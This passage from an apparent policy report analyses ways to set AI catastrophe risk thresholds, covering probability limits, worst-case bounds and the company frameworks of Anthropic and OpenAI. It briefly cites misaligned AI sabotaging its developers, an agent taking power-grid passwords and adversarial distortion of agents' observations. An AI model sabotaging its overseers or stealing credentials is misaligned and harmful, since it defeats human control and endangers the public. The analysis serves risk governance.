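3. It finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Besides the risk models, it can use records of near misses and small-scale harm, and it can check how much the answer depends on each assumption.
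4. It chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back below the threshold, and requires them for any model that reaches that level of ability.

Suppose a company allows an AI model to raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people by at most 1 in 10,000. In its risk model, the company assumes that 50 people a year would try to build a weapon with the AI model's help, and that 1 in 1,000 finished weapons would kill that many. To stay within the limit, each person can have at most a 0.2% chance of finishing a weapon. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at the level that would give a novice that chance.

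If 500 people would try, the permitted chance falls to 0.02%. No test of the model can show whether 50 or 500 is right. Governments have intelligence about potential attackers, while companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed for the calculation.

Koessler and colleagues warned that a company may set its capability thresholds too strictly if it ignores the likelihood of harm, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. The calculation above could therefore lead to a looser capability threshold as well as a stricter one.

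There are three other arguments for risk thresholds. A risk threshold is defined by harm to society, so a company cannot meet it by controlling harmless abilities. It ties the risk estimate to a decision, which makes the estimate harder to ignore. It also leaves companies free to invent better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular measures may soon be out of date.

The main argument against them is the difficulty of estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues also answer three others:

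- **General-purpose technology.** Like electricity, AI has countless effects that its makers cannot foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already separate causing harm from being responsible for it, and that regulators can specify which effects count. Their example of a rule would include attacks by people using a model but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.
- **Biased estimates.** A company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also split the question, so that separate assessors judge the stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release.
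- **Disputed values.** A threshold puts a limit on acceptable deaths, and people disagree about what that limit should be. Companies already make this choice whenever they release a model, however, without stating it.

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions, not determine them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that is estimated to allow too much risk, because the capability is very useful or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate.

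That last permission weakens the proposal. Limits are fixed in advance partly because companies have an incentive to excuse a risk once they have measured it, and a company can nearly always find grounds to distrust an estimate of an AI catastrophe. In aviation, judgement mostly adds requirements to the numerical limit, but under this proposal it can also remove the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the thresholds, which suggests that a regulator should also decide when a company may set one aside.

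### Choosing a number for AI

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number. They describe three ways regulators have chosen one: studying the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, and comparing costs with benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, and many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death.

Copying an F-N line would set extremely strict limits for the largest disasters. The British line would allow an event that kills 6 billion people about once in 600 billion years. The collider physicists whom Kent criticised had calculated an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years, about 1,200 times what the line would allow over that period. Their experiment may have carried no risk, but the bound alone would not have satisfied the British line. An AI company would also struggle to show that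 its risk was low enough, and it would have far less established science to support its case.

Shipping regulators instead worked out how much benefit aviation brings for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. But they note that measuring benefit by revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

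Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies and governments on setting thresholds but do not draw explicit red lines. They warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe involve debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend adding a margin of safety and accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

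A margin of safety settles some cases, but it can let the most pessimistic credible expert decide the outcome. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The model could pass or fail, depending on which estimate the regulator uses. If the regulator requires the whole range to lie below the limit, the model fails because the highest estimate exceeds it.

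### Harm beyond the severity floor

A single probability limit does not account for how far a catastrophe exceeds the severity floor. Suppose Option D has a 1 in a million chance of causing a billion deaths and otherwise causes no harm. It passes the earlier limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 or more deaths by a factor of 100, yet its expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A safeguard that reduced the toll from a billion to 10,000 would also not help a company meet this limit, because both tolls are above the floor.

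An F-N line fixes this by adding limits at higher death tolls. If the chance of a billion deaths in Option D is per year, it is 100,000 times the British line's limit.

The other remedy is a cap on the tail average. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, give the standard formula. If q is the stated worst fraction of outcomes, the tail average is

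min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / q }.

Here v is a trial cutoff, and max(L − v, 0) is the amount by which harm exceeds it. The formula reaches its minimum when v separates the worst fraction q of outcomes from the rest. At that point, it adds the average excess within that fraction to v, which gives the fraction's average harm.

The next table sets q at 1 in 10,000 and applies the formula to Option D and the three options from the first section.

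| Option | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Expected deaths | Tail average, worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 deaths for certain | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| B: 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| C: 1 in a billion chance of a billion deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 | 10,000 |
| D: 1 in a million chance of a billion deaths | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 10 million |

Every outcome of A causes 500 deaths, so its tail average is 500. B's disaster has a probability above 1 in 10,000, so all of B's worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes are disasters. C's disaster, which causes a billion deaths, is much rarer, so C's worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes also include many with no deaths. C's tail average is its 1 expected death divided by 1/10,000, which is 10,000 deaths.

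A cap on the tail average can replace the probability limit. If the chance of 1,000 or more deaths were at least 1 in 10,000, every outcome in the worst 1 in 10,000 would involve at least 1,000 deaths, so their average would be at least 1,000. A cap just below 1,000 therefore keeps the chance below 1 in 10,000. It would reject B, C and D but allow A, which kills 500 people for certain, so a regulator might also want an expected-harm limit.

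Both remedies lose much of the practical advantage of a probability limit, because they depend on the size of the rarest disasters. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, if each tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster four times less likely instead of five, the tail average would rise from about 127,000 deaths to about 406,000. This is roughly the same threefold increase as in expected deaths.

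Engineers can use the tail average more easily. Kim and Oh trained robots to keep the tail average of a safety cost below a limit, and they report that earlier methods of this kind broke safety limits less often than methods that capped only the average. But their calculation assumes that the total cost follows a bell curve. Applied to deaths in a catastrophe, that assumption would rule out the heavy tail that makes the problem hard.

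### Using up the permitted failures

A company may take all the risk that a probability limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. Control engineers have seen computer programs do this. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied programs that minimise an objective while keeping the probability of success above a set level.

Their simplest example has two actions. Doing nothing is free and always fails. Trying costs one unit and succeeds half the time. If the rule requires success at least 25% of the time, the cheapest policy is to toss a coin and try only on heads. This policy succeeds exactly 25% of the time, although trying every time would double that.

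They then simulated a delivery robot that had to reach a target safely in at least 60% of runs while moving as little as possible. Under the standard method, the robot barely moved from the start in some runs and took a long, safe route in the others. The figures below show average movement over 1,000 simulated runs of each method in each of four layouts.

| Layout | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method |
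|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The new method ignores the cost of failed runs, so the robot gains nothing by giving up. It tries to reach the target every time and fails only when a risky manoeuvre goes wrong. The cost of successful runs fell by 1% to 24%.

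Schmid and colleagues had to close a loophole in this remedy. If the program counted the cost of every successful run and of no failed run, it could improve its score by turning high-cost successes into failures. Their method therefore also ignores successful runs above a certain cost, so making them fail no longer improves the score. When several policies score equally well, a second calculation can pick the safest, which in the two-action example is to try every time.

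The remedy changed why the robot failed but did not make it fail less often, since both methods had the same target success rate of 60%. It would also do little to change an AI company's incentives, because a company that drops a safeguard saves money whether or not a catastrophe follows, whereas the robot saved energy only in the runs it abandoned.

The earlier release example shows the difference if the chance of a catastrophe without the safeguard is 1 in 10,000. Counting the $5 billion in benefits only if no catastrophe occurs lowers their expected value by only $500,000. The company still saves $0.2 billion by leaving out the safeguard, and the model still meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

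The British duty would require the safeguard because the safeguard prevents 50 expected deaths, a benefit worth $0.5 billion at $10 million per death, which is more than twice its cost. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the benefit would fall to $0.05 billion, a quarter of the cost. The company would then have to pay for the safeguard only if the regulator multiplied the benefit by at least four.

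## The case for bounding the worst case

A regulator can apply a worst-case bound without estimating how likely each scenario is, which is attractive because such estimates are unreliable for AI. But people use "worst case" for three different quantities, and an argument for limiting one may not support limiting the others.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Let L(x) be the harm in scenario x.

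- **The worst possible outcome.** A limit on this requires L(x) ≤ m for every scenario x that could happen, however unlikely.
- **The worst credible outcome.** The regulator lists a set S of scenarios that it considers credible and requires max L(x) ≤ m, where the maximum covers only the scenarios in S.
- **The highest credible probability.** Several assessors estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If Pᵢ is the probability according to assessor i, the rule requires max Pᵢ(L ≥ s) ≤ p, where the maximum covers every assessor whom the regulator considers credible.

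A limit on the highest credible probability is a probability limit applied to the most pessimistic estimate, so assessors still have to supply numbers.

Option C from the first section, which has a 1 in a billion chance of a billion deaths, can pass some of these limits and fail others. It fails a cap of 10,000 deaths on the worst possible outcome. If the regulator leaves scenarios rarer than 1 in a million out of S, the worst credible outcome is no deaths, so Option C passes a cap on that outcome. It also passes a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the highest credible probability, unless a credible assessor puts the chance closer to 1 in 1,000.

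Nobody can check a general-purpose technology against a limit on the worst possible outcome, because nobody can list everything that could happen. In practice, a regulator has to choose between limiting expected harm and limiting the probability of harm.

### Choosing without probabilities

The best-known worst-case rule is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(a, x) is the harm from option a in scenario x, that means choosing the a with the smallest value of

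max over x in S of L(a, x).

Maximin compares options, whereas a worst-case bound sets a fixed ceiling. If every option could kill more than 10,000 people, a bound of 10,000 forbids all of them, but maximin still selects the one whose worst case kills the fewest people.

Few people would use maximin for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with two scenarios. Option A is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while option B is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin favours option A, which gives up 8 units in the first scenario to gain 1 in the second. That would be hard to defend if the first scenario had a 99% chance.

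Defenders of maximin therefore usually reserve it for deep uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes an urn of 250 balls. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one, but does not know how many there are of each. Sunstein suggests that the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is similarly unknown, and sees no basis for putting it at 10% rather than 60%.

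Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for practical policy. Whether a person at a crossing crosses or waits, the choice implies some view of the danger. A regulator who allows or blocks a technology also acts as if certain probabilities were true. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this does not show the dogs know the odds. Both are partly right, because a regulator has to act on some implied probability but may have so little evidence for it that a modest change of opinion would reverse the decision.

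The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of a just society. Rawls treated it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gave three conditions for using it. Stephen Gardiner turned these into a precautionary principle in 2006 and added a fourth. On Gardiner's version, maximin is reasonable when:

1. decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
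2. they care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner imagined a choice between two gambles. One ends in either $100 or being shot, and the other ends in either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the chance of being shot.

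Releasing a frontier model may well meet conditions 1 and 3, but condition 2 is harder to meet. In the earlier release example, holding the model back gives up $5 billion. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner thought climate policy met condition 2 because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that applying maximin to climate policy would make energy far more expensive and probably increase poverty.

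But if people do care little about the gains, the principle is close to trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein therefore replaces condition 2 with a comparison between how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. If the figures were reversed, the case for a ban would be strong. The comparison requires a rough idea of the size of each outcome but no probabilities.

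In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most cases because it is likely to reduce well-being. But the 2024 paper concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of its examples.

### The argument from irreversible ruin

A stricter argument makes no exception for large benefits. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. They argue that a society that accepts one small risk of ruin and survives will have the same reasons to accept another. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of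 ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

They also argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for such risks. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. No finite benefit can outweigh that. Anyone proposing an activity that might cause ruin must therefore show with near-certainty that it is safe. (Some AI companies put a similar burden on themselves for particular capabilities, through rule-out triggers.)

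Taleb and colleagues apply this only to harm that is irreversible and could spread through an entire system. They exempt nuclear power on a small scale because its accidents are local and well studied, but include genetically modified crops because they can spread uncontrollably. By 2024, Sunstein thought nuclear power and modified crops looked "badly out of date" as examples of where to apply maximin. A plausible story about irreversible harm can seem much weaker a few decades later.

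The argument from repeated exposure supports a limit on the total risk over a long period, which is a probability limit. It does not show that every individual risk of ruin is unacceptable, because ruin becomes almost certain only if the exposures continue and the risk of each one does not shrink fast enough. If the first exposure carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 1 in 5,000.

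If extinction counts as infinite harm and inaction also carries some chance of it, then every option has infinite expected harm, and the calculation cannot rank them. A regulator could choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but would then need the probabilities that a worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years, but AI has no comparable record. Phillips-Robins also finds an infinite value for extinction implausible, for much the same reason as Nordhaus.

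Whether a society can recover still matters. After a disaster that kills a million people, the survivors can learn from it and change the rules before the next one. Extinction would leave nobody to learn, so a limit based on past accidents would come too late to prevent it.

### Designing against a defined set of accidents

Nuclear engineers have made a worst-case rule workable by fixing the set of scenarios. Besides meeting the probability limits described earlier, a plant must be designed on the assumption that certain accidents will happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines these as accidents that a facility must withstand without losing the systems it needs to protect public health and safety.

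The method has three steps:

1. The regulator and the designer settle on a list of accidents. A standard one is a loss of cooling water, up to a complete break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system.
2. The designer assumes that each accident happens. From this point on, its probability makes no difference.
3. The designer shows that damage to the fuel and the release of radioactive material would stay within authorised limits.

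Some possible accidents are not on the list. An archived definition, *Beyond design-basis accidents*, describes these as sequences of events that designers did not fully consider because they were "judged to be too unlikely". Analysts still study them to find out what the plant could survive. International practice now also includes an intermediate group. According to *Considerations for the Practical Application of the Safety …*, a set of slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency, designers must consider some conditions more severe than the design-basis accidents, sometimes including a melted core. They may use best estimates for these conditions, but releases must still stay within acceptable limits.

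Probability therefore enters the method when someone decides which accidents to include. Judging whether an accident is likely enough to include is easier than estimating its probability. Everyone can then check the design against the same list. The method's weakness is that it doesn't cover accidents that exceed the assumptions behind the list. In 2011, a tsunami much higher than the designers had allowed for flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

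An AI regulator could write a similar list. It might include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a novice seeking help with a pathogen, and an AI agent that obtains passwords for a power company's network. The developer would have to assume that each of these happens and show that the harm stays below a ceiling. But a reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material, which sets a physical maximum for the release, while no such maximum exists for how many times a stolen model could be copied or how many people a new pathogen could infect.

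AI also has to withstand intelligent attackers, who look for whatever the list left out. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for attackers in reinforcement learning by replacing the ordinary limit on an agent's expected safety cost. The new limit applies to the highest expected cost that an attacker could cause by distorting each of the agent's observations within a fixed range. Chance events are still weighted by their probabilities, so only the attacker's choices receive worst-case treatment.

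Earlier defences had mostly considered distortions one step at a time. Xu and colleagues also allowed an attacker to coordinate distortions over many steps and gradually strengthen them. Against such attacks, their method reduced the safety cost by a factor of up to 190. An agent trained to resist isolated distortions could therefore remain highly vulnerable to coordinated ones, even if no single distortion was larger than expected. Xu and colleagues' guarantee is also limited, because it covers only distortions within the range they chose.

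### When two assessors disagree

Suppose a regulator limits the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, and two credible assessors examine the same model. One puts the chance at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 100. Whether the model passes depends on how the regulator combines their estimates.

| Method | Combined estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | Fails by a factor of 100 |
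| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 200 | Fails by a factor of 50 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | Just meets the limit |

The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², is half their sum, so it depends almost entirely on the larger one. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻⁴, which is halfway between them in powers of ten.

A regulator who thinks each assessor is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean. There is then a 50% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 1 in a million and a 50% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability is

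½ × 0.000001 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.0050005,

or about 1 in 200. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected toll is about 5,000. Nothing else about the disagreement affects either figure. Had both assessors said 1 in 200, the regulator would have reached the same decision. (If the assessors also disagreed about the number of deaths, the regulator would have to multiply each probability by its own death toll before averaging, to find the expected harm.)

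The geometric mean is appealing because it treats being wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction as equally serious, but it discounts the pessimist even when the two assessors are equally trusted. If one says 1 in 100 and the other says 1 in a million, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. A regulator could get a weighted average that low only by giving the pessimist about 1% of the weight, as if 100 assessors had said 1 in a million and one had said 1 in 100.

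An ambiguity-averse regulator needs to know more than the mean of the risk estimates. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, describes ambiguity-aversion as deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can assign sharp ones. In the strongest form of ambiguity-aversion, the regulator uses only the highest estimate. Suppose the limit were 1 in 150. A regulator who averages the estimates would approve the model whether the assessors had agreed on 1 in 200 or split between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. A regulator who uses only the highest estimate would approve it only if they had agreed, because the highest estimate in the split case, 1 in 100, exceeds the limit.

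The ambiguity-averse regulator can object that equal weights are arbitrary. Sunstein makes the same criticism of treating every possibility as equally likely when there is no evidence either way. But a rule that uses the highest estimate also depends on a judgement about the assessors, and a cruder one, because it counts each of them as either credible or not. A company could lower the result by discrediting one pessimist, or an opponent could raise it by finding one. Averaging reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With nine assessors at 1 in a million and one at 1 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 1,000, still ten times the limit.

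Buchak argues that precaution has a better foundation in risk-avoidance, which means keeping the probabilities but giving more weight to bad outcomes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out the method. For a choice with two outcomes, where q is the probability of the better one, the value is

worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

Someone who is neutral about risk sets r(q) equal to q, while someone more cautious might use q². In the release example with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and no extra safeguard, the net benefit was $4 billion. Using q² roughly doubles the weight on the catastrophe and lowers the figure to $3 billion, and using q⁵ would reduce it to about zero. The method approaches maximin only as the power increases without limit, so a regulator can be very cautious and still give weight to outcomes other than the worst.

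Buchak adds the ethical argument that someone choosing for strangers should assume those strangers are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, because reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take. The argument applies better to AI than to most technologies, because many of the people at risk have no say in whether a model is released.

Holding the model back in the two-assessor case does not require special caution, though. If the chance is 1 in 200, the release has an expected loss of $50 billion and benefits of $5 billion. A risk-neutral regulator would hold the model back even though the other assessor put the chance at only 1 in a million.

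### Catastrophic scenarios on both sides

Almost any action could end in catastrophe. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term side effect that trials missed. In the worst case, millions of people would take the drug and suffer the side effect, so maximin would require a regulator to reject it.

Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to prevent this by excluding unrealistic outcomes. Phillips-Robins replies that a threshold for what is realistic brings probabilities back, and that a regulator who has them might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. The threshold would also have to vary by hazard, because a 0.01% risk of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory was not.

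The philosopher David Resnik would judge whether a threat is plausible from scientific arguments, such as whether it has a precedent and how well it fits with other knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A regulator could use these tests without estimating a probability. They would exclude many fanciful scenarios, but they help little with dangers that have a clear mechanism and no precedent. Much of the concern about AI is about dangers of this kind.

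Stopping can be catastrophic too. AI might help to cure the worst diseases, and research on new pathogens might either prevent a pandemic or start one. Phillips-Robins points out that every pandemic policy leaves some chance of disaster, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one to another. A supporter of maximin can reply that human extinction is worse than going without new cures. That reply works if only one option could lead to extinction. If a model might also help to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, both options have the same worst outcome, and the regulator has to ask which option is more likely to lead to it.

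An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how the choice of scenarios can determine the result. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the iron acetate's side effects have a value of −5. Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen.

| Action | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
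|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, the officials should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of adding iron acetate (−17). But if they rule out the scenario in which the lake is certain to die anyway, the worst outcome of adding iron acetate becomes −5, and under maximin they should add it, even without new evidence about the other scenarios.

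Another rule, minimax regret, takes lost opportunities into account. Regret is the difference between the result of an action and the best result available in the same scenario, and the rule selects the action with the smallest maximum regret. Adding iron acetate has a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the treatment would have saved the lake. The rule therefore selects adding it, whether or not the scenario in which the lake dies anyway is included. Hansson nevertheless preferred maximin as an interpretation of precaution, because taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes.

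Averages also depend on the choice of scenarios. But a very unlikely scenario can determine the worst case by itself, while it usually changes an average only slightly unless its harm is enormous. A regulator can at least fix the list of scenarios before a company applies for approval, and require it to include the dangers of delay. This would make it harder for either side to choose scenarios that suit it.

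### Large benefits and a limited bound

Many economists rejected Rawls's use of maximin because they thought it required infinite risk aversion, meaning that no benefit, however large or likely, could make up for a slightly worse worst case. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when nobody can assign any probabilities, because there is then no small probability to exaggerate. But he accepts that it can apply when the probability has known bounds. If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule that treats it like a 50% chance ignores how unlikely the disaster is.

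Known bounds on the probability of catastrophe sometimes make the decision easy. In the release example, the expected loss equals the $5 billion in benefits when that probability is 1 in 2,000. Releasing the model would pass a cost-benefit test if every credible estimate were below that figure, and fail if every one were above it. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis where it works. It does not settle the dispute between the two assessors, because their estimates fall on either side of 1 in 2,000.

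Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces several catastrophes of unknown probability along with other serious dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends its whole budget on preventing one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for dangers that are almost certain to occur.

These objections apply less to a worst-case bound than to maximin, because a bound need not settle every choice. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose how a society should distribute goods. Most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Similarly, a regulator could forbid any release that breaks the bound in a credible scenario, then use costs and benefits to choose among the remaining options.

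A bound that covers only credible scenarios still depends on probability and does not rule out something worse. But it can require safeguards that work even if the developer has misjudged how likely an attack is. The case is strongest for safeguards that keep mistakes reversible. Wachi and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning assumes an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false if a catastrophic action leaves it unable to recover. Some researchers have instead required the agent to keep a way back to its original safe state. Similarly, an AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers if something goes wrong, but it cannot take back copies of weights it has published.

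Delay also keeps options open, and it comes closer than a ban to meeting Gardiner's condition about small losses. A six-month delay that cost a tenth of the $5 billion in benefits would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000. A long series of delays would eventually cost as much as a ban.

The bound is hardest to apply to a transmissible pathogen, because once an outbreak begins, nothing the developer does to its model can cap the number of deaths. The developer can meet the bound only by arguing that its safeguards make the scenario too unlikely to belong on the list, so the regulator still has to judge a probability.

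## Which form company safety frameworks use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but none of them commits to one of the three forms throughout. Most of their capability thresholds depend on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Once a model reaches a threshold, its safeguards usually have to keep a catastrophe from becoming much more likely, which is a probability limit without a number. The final decision to release a model rests on a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, or that the benefits justify it. That judgement could use any of the three forms.

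### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems (those that act against their developers' intentions), and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends an industry-wide safety standard for each threshold. It then decides whether the benefits of its own models justify the risks.

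| Stage | Condition | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: known weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Undetermined, because the condition is an ability |
| Trigger: novel weapons | The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 | Undetermined, but with a severity floor in words |
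| Trigger: sabotage | It is plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Worst credible case |
| Trigger: automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause | Undetermined, because the condition is an ability or a speed |
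| Safeguards: known and novel weapons | Attackers do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | Probability limit on the increase, without a number |
| Safeguards: sabotage | AI systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind | Worst-case wording |
| Safeguards: automated research | Even attackers backed by leading states do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Probability limit, applied to the worst credible attacker |
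| Final decision | The benefits justify the risks | Undetermined, but closest to expected harm |

The sabotage trigger combines a limit on the worst credible outcome with a limit on probability. Like the first, it sets a low bar for evidence, because the outcome only has to be "plausible". But that outcome is an increase in the probability of a later catastrophe.

"Significantly more likely" has at least two meanings. The standard could limit the ratio of the chance of a catastrophe with the model to the chance without it, or the difference between the two. If a model raises the chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 10 and the difference is 9 in a million. If it raises the chance from 10% to 11%, the ratio is 1.1 and the difference is 10,000 in a million. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the first model adds 9 expected deaths and the second adds 10,000. A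 company that limited the ratio might reject the first model and approve the second.

A developer must make a "strong argument" that it meets each standard. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has reached a threshold or which safeguards would be enough, so it describes the argument a developer should make instead of listing required controls. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic acknowledges that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

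The standards are also recommendations. Anthropic's previous policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Under the current policy, the company expects to keep meeting the standards for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. Some of its commitments to delay a model also depend on what competitors do. It makes firmer promises about particular measures, such as keeping its existing protections against biological misuse.

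Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety official make the final decision in most cases. A cost-benefit analysis would normally use expected harm, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to calculate it and sets no ceiling on it, so a large enough benefit could justify any level of risk. The policy describes a catastrophe with examples, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, rather than with a number.

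### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI applies two frameworks to its most capable models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

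The *Preparedness Framework* sets the clearer minimum for severity. It covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Stage | Condition | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which abilities to track | There is a plausible route to severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy | Worst credible case |
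| Trigger: High | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Mostly probability |
| Trigger: Critical | The model creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, without precedent | Undetermined |
| Safeguards | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Probability limit, without a number |
| Final decision | Company leaders accept or reject an internal safety group's advice on whether the safeguards meet that standard | The same probability limit |

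The rule for safeguards comes close to P(L ≥ s) ≤ p, because OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is once the safeguards are in place. The severity floor s is in the thousands, but OpenAI gives no value for p. "Minimize" on its own would resemble the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but "sufficiently" implies that some level of risk is low enough, and only OpenAI knows that level. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

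The newer framework has a much lower severity floor, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The older framework's floor of "thousands" of deaths is 40 times as high even if it means only 2,000. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people would count under the newer framework but fall below the older one's floor for deaths.

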